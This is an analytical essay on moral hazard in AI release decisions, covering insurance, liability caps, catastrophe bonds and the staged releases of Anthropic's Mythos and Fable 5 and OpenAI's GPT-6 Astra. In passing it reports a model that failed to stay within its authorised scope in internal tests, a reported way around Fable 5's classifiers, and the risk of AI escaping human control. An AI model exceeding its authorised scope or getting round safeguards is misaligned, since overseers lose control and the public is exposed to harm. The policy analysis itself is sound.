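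A financing guarantee can reduce what victims collect, even though, unlike a liability shield, it doesn't change what they can claim in court. Lenders with a claim on a data centre normally get paid from its sale before accident victims do. If the $10 billion centre kept its full value and the developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe, victims could receive up to $4 billion from it if lenders had provided $6 billion, but only up to $1 billion if lenders had provided $9 billion. A guarantee could therefore leave developers less able to pay for harm by encouraging them to borrow more.

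Altman had separately told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort for AI. During the dispute, he explained that he had meant a catastrophe only a government could deal with, such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that he didn't want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. He is probably right that a government would step in after such an attack, even if it had promised not to. Whether that help also protects the developer depends on who ultimately pays. Under the Superfund law, the federal government can clean up a polluted site and then sue the polluter for the cost. A similar rule for AI would let the government restore a power grid immediately before recovering the cost from the developer.

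## Insurance for AI developers

Liability insurance reduces what a developer would lose from a dangerous release. But the insurer would have to pay if something went wrong, so it may demand precautions the developer would otherwise skip.

### How an insurer can change a release decision

In the earlier example, a public release earns the developer $1 billion more than a restricted one but adds five percentage points to the chance of a $30 billion attack. If an insurer covered the whole loss, which is far more than any insurer would offer today, the developer's choice would depend on the policy's terms.

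| What the insurer does | Developer's extra cost from a public release | Its choice | Added harm to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the same premium either way | Nothing | Public | $1.5 billion |
| Makes the developer pay the first $5 billion of any loss | $0.25 billion | Public | $1.5 billion |
| Charges $1.5 billion more for a public release | $1.5 billion | Restricted | None |
| Requires a safeguard costing $0.2 billion and charges for the remaining risk | $0.5 billion | Public | $0.3 billion |
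| Refuses to cover harm from a public release | $1.5 billion | Restricted | None |

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, does little to prevent rare catastrophes because the policyholder will probably never have to pay it. This developer would still choose the public release unless its deductible exceeded $20 billion.

A risk-based premium works if the public release costs at least $1 billion more to insure, so the insurer must recognise at least two-thirds of the added risk. If the insurer sets its price once a year and the developer releases several models in that time, the price affects a release only if the developer expects that release to raise its premium at the next renewal.

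An insurer's inspection can make a release safer without stopping it. In the table, the insurer finds a safeguard that cuts the added chance of an attack from five percentage points to one, and the developer still gains $0.5 billion by releasing the model publicly. Trout cites a study of American motorists who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount and became 30 per cent safer. These motorists were already safer than average, so reckless drivers might respond differently.

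If an insurer refuses to cover a model, the developer bears the whole loss from any harm it causes. This deters a developer that could pay for the loss, but a developer with only $12 billion would release the model uninsured unless the law required insurance. An insurer can also exclude one kind of harm, such as attacks on power grids, and cover the rest. This prevents moral hazard for the excluded harm, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to check the model for that risk.

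An insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke a promise, for example by skipping an agreed test. This encourages the developer to keep its promises, but victims may go unpaid if it breaks one and then goes bankrupt.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if the company was taking too little care before it was insured. A company will already take the right amount of care if it must pay for all the harm it does, can afford to, and judges the risk correctly. An insurer can't improve on that, and can at best undo the moral hazard that its own cover creates.

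Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes, but competition has cut its spending to $40 million. Insurance leads it to cut another $10 million, but the insurer's conditions require it to spend $30 million more. It ends up spending $60 million, which is still too little but more than before. If the insurer's conditions had added only $5 million, insurance would have reduced its spending to $35 million.

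The other requirement is that the insurer can correct the problem. Trout finds that this ability depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers study a few large customers more closely than many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record of preventing losses. Competition between insurers can weaken prevention, since an insurer that pays for safety research may lose customers to a cheaper rival that copies the results.

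Liability insurers can also save money by hiring better lawyers instead of preventing harm. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best when the law leaves little room to argue about who was at fault.

The pollution studies Trout cites fit this account. Insurance sometimes made routine pollution worse, but it seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks. Trout doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be for AI. His account also fits accidents better than misuse, because attackers adapt to each new safeguard, which makes crime harder for insurers to prevent.

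Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he says he finished this research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. He also sees little case for making developers insure against everyday product failures, which is somewhat reassuring because start-ups like his employer have been selling that kind of cover.

### Why AI developers may take too little care

In 2024, Trout argued that the main problem was that developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He tested this in 2025 by asking whether each developer could pay $20 billion, the most he thinks private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but many start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, but their investors might also have pulled out. To his surprise, he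 concluded that inability to pay was not the main reason for carelessness.

That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which is based on what insurers can pay rather than how much harm a model could do. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. A company with net assets of $400 billion could pay only 2.5 per cent of that. Every developer would be judgment-proof if its model helped someone start a similar pandemic.

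Trout puts more weight on competition. Customers reward a developer for fixing everyday errors, but they hardly notice when it makes a rare disaster less likely. A start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit that may never come. Safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it, and one company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

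Overconfidence makes this worse. Technology start-up founders tend to be optimistic and comfortable with risk, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with its own money at stake has reason to be more pessimistic.

Trout argues that developers neglect the risk of catastrophe, citing reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that spending on safety is too low but doesn't show by how much, and it predates Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

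If competition is the main problem, a single insurer for all frontier developers could help a lot, because it could require the same tests of everyone. Competing insurers would find this harder, because a developer could switch to whichever one required the least.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government pressure. He would require only the leading developers to buy cover. Each would need at least about $2 billion for named catastrophes, and the policy couldn't exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. If a law instead required many AI companies to buy around $100 million of general cover, he expects that insurers would compete on price and learn about the risks only as claims came in.

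Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered each year, even for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. He thinks they would probably offer no cover above $500 million. A $2 billion policy at 10 per cent would cost $200 million a year. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual insurer, and he wants the government to threaten to make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price, if developers don't.

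A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. The members would have a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do. But if they were all eager to release stronger models, they might agree on lenient rules.

### Testing the $200 billion cap

Trout's 2024 proposal, modelled on nuclear power, combined compulsory insurance with new liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so they could claim only from the developer, not its suppliers or customers, and total liability would be capped.

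Trout argues that a cap keeps insurance affordable and does little harm if it is well above what the developer could pay. He claims that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them much more careful. He offers no calculation or source for this figure.

Suppose a public release would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $16 trillion, an expected harm of $1.6 billion. A $200 million safeguard would halve that chance. Assume for now that the developer could pay any amount it owed.

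| Liability cap | Expected liability without the safeguard | Saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| $5 trillion | $500 million | $250 million | Yes |
| None | $1.6 billion | $800 million | Yes |

In this example, raising the cap makes the developer more careful only once the cap passes $4 trillion. The claim is more accurate in practice because nobody could pay that much. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. The developer would also buy any safeguard that costs less than $10 million, whatever the cap.

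But $200 billion may be too low by Trout's own standard. He wants the cap well above what a developer could pay, yet the largest technology companies have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and stock market values in the trillions. The cap would let these companies keep money that could have gone to victims.

Trout also treats lower activity as a drawback, but activity can fall because a developer decides against a dangerous release. Suppose no safeguard is available and a public release would earn $1 billion more than a restricted one. A developer liable for all the harm would expect to pay $1.6 billion in damages, so it would restrict the model. If its liability were capped at $200 billion, it would expect to pay $20 million and would release the model publicly.

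### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most incidents and usually kept them quiet. Past claims were also a poor guide to future ones, since attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

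Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but often not whether the encryption was set up properly. Insurers that asked for more information risked losing business to less demanding rivals. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount.

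After an attack, insurers often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use it in court. The insurers then lost the information they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also agree less about how to make an AI system safe than about how to protect a network. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, which would give regulators and insurers better data.

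The article describes insurers' practices but doesn't compare attacks on insured and uninsured companies. It is good evidence that insurers missed opportunities to improve security, but weaker evidence on whether insurance made companies more careless.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published their article and later a reply by Trout alone, which had first appeared on the website Lawfare. He says cyber insurers have recently improved, as they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that insurers can test an AI model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor.

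Trout also argues that crude premiums are useful. Premiums that rise with a developer's size and number of users would make expansion more expensive, even if the insurer can't judge the developer's precautions. That could slow the industry as a whole, but it wouldn't steer a developer away from its most dangerous model, because a premium based on revenue is the same for a model that can help design a weapon as for a harmless model that sells equally well.

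The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Trout agrees that insurance will fail without help from governments, and he also wants more reporting. The record of cyber insurance applies most directly to the thousands of businesses that use AI, which insurers can't afford to examine one by one. A specialist insurer with five or six frontier developers as customers could send engineers to each one, but it would still have to judge technology that changes every few months and that the developers understand far better.

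### What insurers were selling in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common, so they don't mention it, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. But more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Press reports from April said regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Approval allows insurers to add the exclusion but doesn't require them to.

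These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. A hospital without cover for AI-related losses might demand safer products or a promise of compensation from the developer. Or it might avoid AI altogether, which is what CSIS fears most. Any of these responses would put some commercial pressure on developers, though much less if the danger is to strangers who never buy the model.

Frontier developers can buy little insurance. OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Some specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, and Beazley, for example, asks customers how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. But these policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

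A large company can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other risks. If a captive pays for an accident, the loss stays within the group, so captives create little moral hazard unless they pass the risk on to outside insurers. But a captive is unlikely to stop its parent from releasing a profitable model, so Trout would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement.

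### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the cover that insurers won't. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments, called coupons. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and they lose some or all of their money.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by guest contributors to AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers issue such bonds. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay investors more. The authors assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want annual payments of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

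On those figures, the safety score would have little influence on a release. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay $10 million a year at the lowest rate and $14 million at the highest. Few companies would give up a release worth $1 billion to save $4 million. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, each of the five developers would pay $40 million more a year at the highest rate than at the lowest. Saving that much might pay for more testing, but it still wouldn't stop the release.

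The bonds would also need a clear definition of a disaster. Paying only after a court awarded damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would be quick, but the payment might not match the harm done. If the bonds paid out when losses across the industry passed a certain level, nobody would have to identify the responsible developer, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" under ordinary insurance.

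Investors might also want a high price for taking on the risk, because an AI disaster could bring down technology shares just as the bonds lost their value. The paper suggests that if nobody buys the bonds at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers have assumed. That is possible, but investors may instead be avoiding a risk they can't measure.

### How much risk this cover can encourage

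Insurance can't yet do much to encourage frontier developers to take catastrophic risks, because so little cover is available. If OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover applied to the $30 billion attack in the example, it would pay for 1 per cent of the damage and reduce the developer's expected loss from a public release by $15 million. That would change the decision only if it was already very close. Even $15 million is probably an overestimate, since Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

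Insurance could have more effect on how carefully developers prevent smaller harms. A $300 million policy could cover the whole cost of a lawsuit over bad advice from a chatbot, so a developer might take less care to prevent bad advice. But bad advice also annoys customers, which gives the developer another reason to fix the problem.

Uninsured developers may not expect to pay for catastrophes themselves. Bankruptcy limits what they can lose, and they may expect the government to help with the emergency or support an industry it considers essential. Bankruptcy and government help protect a developer much as insurance would, but without a premium or an inspection. Trout thinks government help becomes less likely if a disaster turns politicians against the industry.

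Compulsory insurance could give an insurer a lot of influence without creating much moral hazard. In the example, a $2 billion policy at a fixed premium would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $100 million. But if the law banned uninsured releases, the insurer could block a release worth $1 billion by refusing to cover it.

However, the insurer might not want to, because it would lose at most $2 billion if the attack happened. If it charged an extra $150 million to cover the public release, it would make an average profit of $50 million by allowing a release that does $1.5 billion of expected harm.

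## Societal defences and decisions to release AI models

Insurance covers so little of a catastrophe that it can hardly have affected which models frontier developers release. Outside defences are more likely to have affected releases, because in 2026 large companies began using new models to fix software that the same models could attack. No study appears to have measured whether developers release more when such defences improve, and there have been too few releases for a statistical test. The best evidence is what developers did and the reasons they gave when they had a model they considered dangerous.

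Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best-documented case. The company first gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, and nine weeks later it released a version to the public. We would expect this sequence if societal defences made developers more willing to release dangerous models, but Anthropic gave a different reason for the release.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

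Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

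In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) understood the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic wanted defenders to get ahead of attackers, but it never promised to release the model once defenders were ready. It said a general release would require new safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

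Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily. In a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, the company explains that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. That policy sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks.

By 2 June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that checking, reporting and fixing them was now the slow part. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted a general release as soon as it could do so safely, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other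 developer had the necessary safeguards.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. In its launch post, Anthropic said that its new safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. They send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Outside testers found no general method of defeating the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

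Fable 5 stayed available for only three days. On 12 June, after learning of a reported way around the safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a further classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Secretary had already let some partners return to Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), also gave "appropriate safeguards" as the reason.

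| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Basis for the decision, as Anthropic explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Unrepaired software, a lack of safeguards, and rivals expected to catch up |
| 2 June | Added about 150 organisations | The same, with security requirements for each partner |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 to the public | Safeguards in the model |
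| 1 July | Restored Fable 5 | Stronger safeguards, comparison with other models, and the end of the government's order |
| 6 October | Let security professionals apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks | Checks on who the users are |

### Whether better defences led to the release

Anthropic withheld Mythos partly because software flaws remained unfixed, but it did not cite repairs as a reason to release Fable 5. The launch post credits Project Glasswing with helping defenders secure important software but doesn't report how many flaws they had fixed. The timing also suggests that the release did not wait for defences, because Anthropic had added power, water and healthcare organisations to the project only a week earlier.

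Anthropic also did not need software to be repaired first if its safeguards worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than the older model already on sale, because classifiers consistently pass such requests to that model. More than 95 per cent of sessions never trigger the classifiers. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's valuable capabilities to ordinary customers while withholding the dangerous ones.

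Still, Anthropic's published reasons may not include everything its managers considered, so they don't rule out that repairing flaws also influenced the decision. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way around the safeguards, and the damage will then depend on how many flaws remain. Repairs could therefore tip the decision towards release even if the safeguards hadn't changed, as outside defences did in the earlier example of a $30 billion attack.

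Competition could also explain the release. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to launch Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and it accepted classifiers that would block many harmless requests rather than spend longer making them more precise. It also expected rivals to catch up within a year. Anthropic does not give a rival's progress as the reason for the release in any of its posts, but few companies would announce that. The hurry seems to have led to some extra precaution, as Anthropic moved staff from other teams during the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

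Project Glasswing could add to risk in another way, because it defends against a dangerous capability by giving more people access to it. The project grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. If each organisation had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Such a breach would be less serious than a leak of the model itself, because Anthropic can close a stolen account. But Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation holds the spread of a capability fixed, and a defence like Glasswing spreads the capability even if nobody becomes less careful.

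### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also restricted access to its model's strongest cyber abilities while releasing the model more widely. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

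As with Fable 5, the public release relied on the model's refusals and on limits on who could use it without them. Competition plausibly influenced this release too, since Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 all summer. But OpenAI has also accepted delays. It paused some training during 2026, and it reportedly shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Better-defended hospitals would not have changed that behaviour.

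OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra and loosen its cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. If OpenAI loosens them as defenders repair their systems, that would be more direct evidence that outside defences lead to freer release than anything in the Fable 5 case. Competition would be the better explanation if the loosening follows a rival offering customers more.

### What the developers' own rules allow

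Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do before they release a dangerous model. Some of these frameworks let a developer relax its precautions because of what other companies have done.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. On the same day, Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos available to its staff. The change is defensible because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. But the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic still withheld Mythos six weeks later, but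 that caution depended on its managers' judgment.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that the company's adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework focuses on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so it gives less weight to dangers that existing tools already create.

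These clauses concern rivals and existing tools, not the number of power companies that have repaired their systems. Outside defences could still affect a decision under Meta's test, because a model can't enable an attack that defenders have made impossible.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the release by arguing that safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 was shown finding in the report that worried the government. This is a fair answer to the claim that the report revealed a new danger. But the claim that the model's overall risks were comparable is hard to reconcile with the system card, in which Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological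 weapons was low but higher than for any of its earlier models.

Comparing each model with those already on the market can also let risk build up gradually. If developers accept any new model that is up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest existing one, eight releases at that limit would more than double the risk. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards similarly gives a failure a lower score if widely available tools can already do the same thing, so the same failure will be rated less serious as other models improve.

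### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, opposes trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely. She argues that existing capabilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. A government trying to keep a particular capability from terrorists would therefore have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less likely to succeed.

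Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Utilities can rework their security, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Toner would lengthen the buffer by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier and by delaying their spread for a limited time. She values the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, so her case for adaptation depends on some restraint by developers.

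The benefit of a delay depends on how much defenders do during it, and developers can account for that progress in different ways. Suppose a new model exposes 10,000 serious flaws. One developer waits six months before releasing it, while another waits until defenders have fixed 3,000 of the flaws. If defenders fix 500 a month, both release on the same day. The last column of the table adds up the number of months each remaining flaw stays open after the release.

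| Flaws fixed each month | The developer's rule | Release after | Flaws left at release | Flaw-months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Wait six months | 6 months | 8,500 | 144,500 |
| 250 | Wait for 3,000 repairs | 12 months | 7,000 | 98,000 |
| 500 | Either | 6 months | 7,000 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | Wait six months | 6 months | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | Wait for 3,000 repairs | 3 months | 7,000 | 24,500 |

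If defenders work twice as fast, the developer with a repair target releases three months earlier and attackers still find 7,000 open flaws. Defenders then fix those flaws more quickly, so total exposure halves, whereas with a fixed wait it would have fallen by about five-sixths. The developer with a repair target therefore gives up part of the safety gain for an earlier release, which is partial risk compensation. When repairs are slow, the repair target is safer than the fixed wait. A developer that waited for both six months and 3,000 repairs would get the safer of the two results whether repairs were fast or slow, provided that no rival released a similar model first.

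Toner accepts that adaptation may not always be enough. If several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, she would doubt society's ability to adapt. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of threat.

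### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for treating AI as a normal technology. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose "extraordinary" government restrictions on which models companies can release. They would rather invest in resilience, which they say "does not impose costs on AI companies".

Some supporters of societal defences count it as a merit that these defences could lead developers to release more models. They argue that restricting releases burdens the company that builds a tool rather than the criminal who misuses it, and denies the tool to people who would use it well. They also fear that governments would need ever more control over research to keep such restrictions working. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software, but courts and officials later rolled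 back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years. They are free to anyone, and defenders have made good use of them.

People worried about moral hazard object that developers don't pay for the defences their releases make necessary. If a release forces hospitals and utilities to spend more on security, that spending is part of the release's cost even if no attack succeeds. Suppose an unrestricted release would earn a developer an extra $0.4 billion and do $1.5 billion of expected harm, which potential victims could reduce to $0.2 billion by spending $0.7 billion on defences. Once the model is released, the defences are well worth buying, but the release still leaves potential victims $0.9 billion worse off, more than twice what the developer earns from it. The developer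 will go ahead if it pays for neither the defences nor the harm, but would not if it had to pay for the defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that potential victims will need the defences anyway. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If a rival is about to release a similar model, one developer's restraint only postpones the date by which hospitals must spend the $0.7 billion. Restrictions would then achieve little, whereas better defences would help no matter whose model the attacker used.

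This is a strong reply, but it depends on how long the delay is and what happens during it. Anthropic estimates that other companies will take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, and even a few months could matter to defenders who are working through thousands of known flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this point, saying that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies can't defend themselves the way technology companies can.

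Releasing a model can also speed up the spread of capabilities, because competitors can train their less advanced models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic considers this dangerous enough that it uses classifiers to check for distillation attempts on Fable 5. It also limits the help Fable 5 gives with building other frontier models, because it worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. If these precautions only partly work, an early release gives defenders everywhere less time.

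Someone also has to fund and organise resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on this underwhelming and blame the difficulty of getting many American agencies and legislators to act together. Restricting a few companies is easier, which is partly why they expect governments to be tempted to do it. But if legislators drop limits on releases because they expect better defences, and then fail to fund those defences, potential victims will have neither the limits nor the defences to protect them.

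### Telling prudence from moral hazard

A developer that cares about victims should release models more freely as societal defences improve, because each release does less harm. Freer release in response to better defences is therefore not evidence of moral hazard. A clearer sign would be if a developer relaxed its precautions when its own losses fell but the harm to others did not.

Suppose an unrestricted release would earn an extra $1 billion and cause $4 billion of expected harm if defenders had fixed no flaws. The expected harm falls in proportion to the share of flaws they have fixed.

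| Share of the harm the developer takes into account | It releases once defenders have fixed | Expected harm at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% of the flaws | $1 billion |
| Half | 50% of the flaws | $2 billion |
| One-fifth | None of the flaws | $4 billion |

The first two developers could both truthfully say that they wait for better defences, but they differ in how much they wait for. If a new law limited the first developer's liability and the developer then began releasing models after only half the repairs, that would be moral hazard, because its potential victims would be no better protected than before. If it still waited for 75 per cent of the repairs, the law would not have affected its caution. Competition can also lead a developer to release after fewer repairs, so comparing its behaviour before and after the law works best if no rival launches a similar model around the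 time the law changes.

A developer's response when defences turn out weaker than it thought would also help show its motives. If repairs stalled or failed, a prudent developer would restore some restrictions, while one that had used the defences mainly as an excuse would leave its model as it was.

Project Glasswing improved defences against cyberattacks but not against biological ones. If defences drive release decisions, Anthropic should loosen Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity sooner than those on biology. There is little sign of this so far. The public version launched with both subjects restricted, and Anthropic planned special access for vetted users in both. Even if Anthropic does loosen the cybersecurity restrictions first, better defences might not be the reason. The company might have become better at recognising dangerous cyber requests, or it might restrict biology for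 longer because an engineered disease could do far more damage than most cyberattacks.

Outsiders can't yet run most of these tests. They would need to know how many serious flaws remained open at each release, and how many the developer had decided beforehand were acceptable. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to report within 90 days what it could disclose about its partners' fixes. But it did not say how many repairs it would require before releasing Mythos's cyber abilities to everyone.

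## What the cases share and which conditions preserve caution

The table compares the main cases, including the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Case | What the net covered | Who paid | Did the price follow risk? | Who supervised | What happened to risk-taking | Strength of the evidence |
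|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State deposit insurance in the US, 1910s | Deposits | Member banks | No | State regulators | Rose | Strong |
| German savings banks, until 2001 | All their debts | Local governments | No | Bank regulators | Lending became safer when cover ended, though one study found more risk | Moderate |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Shortages of capital | Taxpayers | No | Bank regulators | Rose within each class of loan | Moderate |
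| Nuclear operators, since 1957 | Claims above a cap | Victims, once the shared fund ran out | Only in the first layer of insurance | The NRC, insurers and INPO | Unknown | Weak |
| Parent companies, from 1998 | Clean-up costs a subsidiary couldn't pay | Mostly government | No price | Environmental regulators | Fewer plants improved their equipment | Moderate |
| Texas drillers, from 2001 | Damage beyond a driller's assets | Drillers, through bonds and insurance | Yes | The state and insurers | Fell | Fairly strong |
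| Hospitals in five states, from 2003–2005 | Claims for pain above a cap | Patients | No price | Health regulators | Preventable harm rose | Moderate, with mixed results elsewhere |
| Makers of old aircraft, from 1994 | Most claims | Owners and passengers | No price | Aviation regulators | Accidents fell as owners took more care | Fairly strong, but only for planes already built |
| Cyber insurance | Losses from attacks | Insurers | Hardly | Insurers, by questionnaire | Unknown | Weak |
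| Terrorism cover, since 2002 | Insurers' largest losses | Taxpayers, with later charges on insurers | No | Insurance regulators | Probably rose among insurers | Limited |

The result for terrorism comes from research that Trout cites, which compared the American programme with similar ones in other developed countries.

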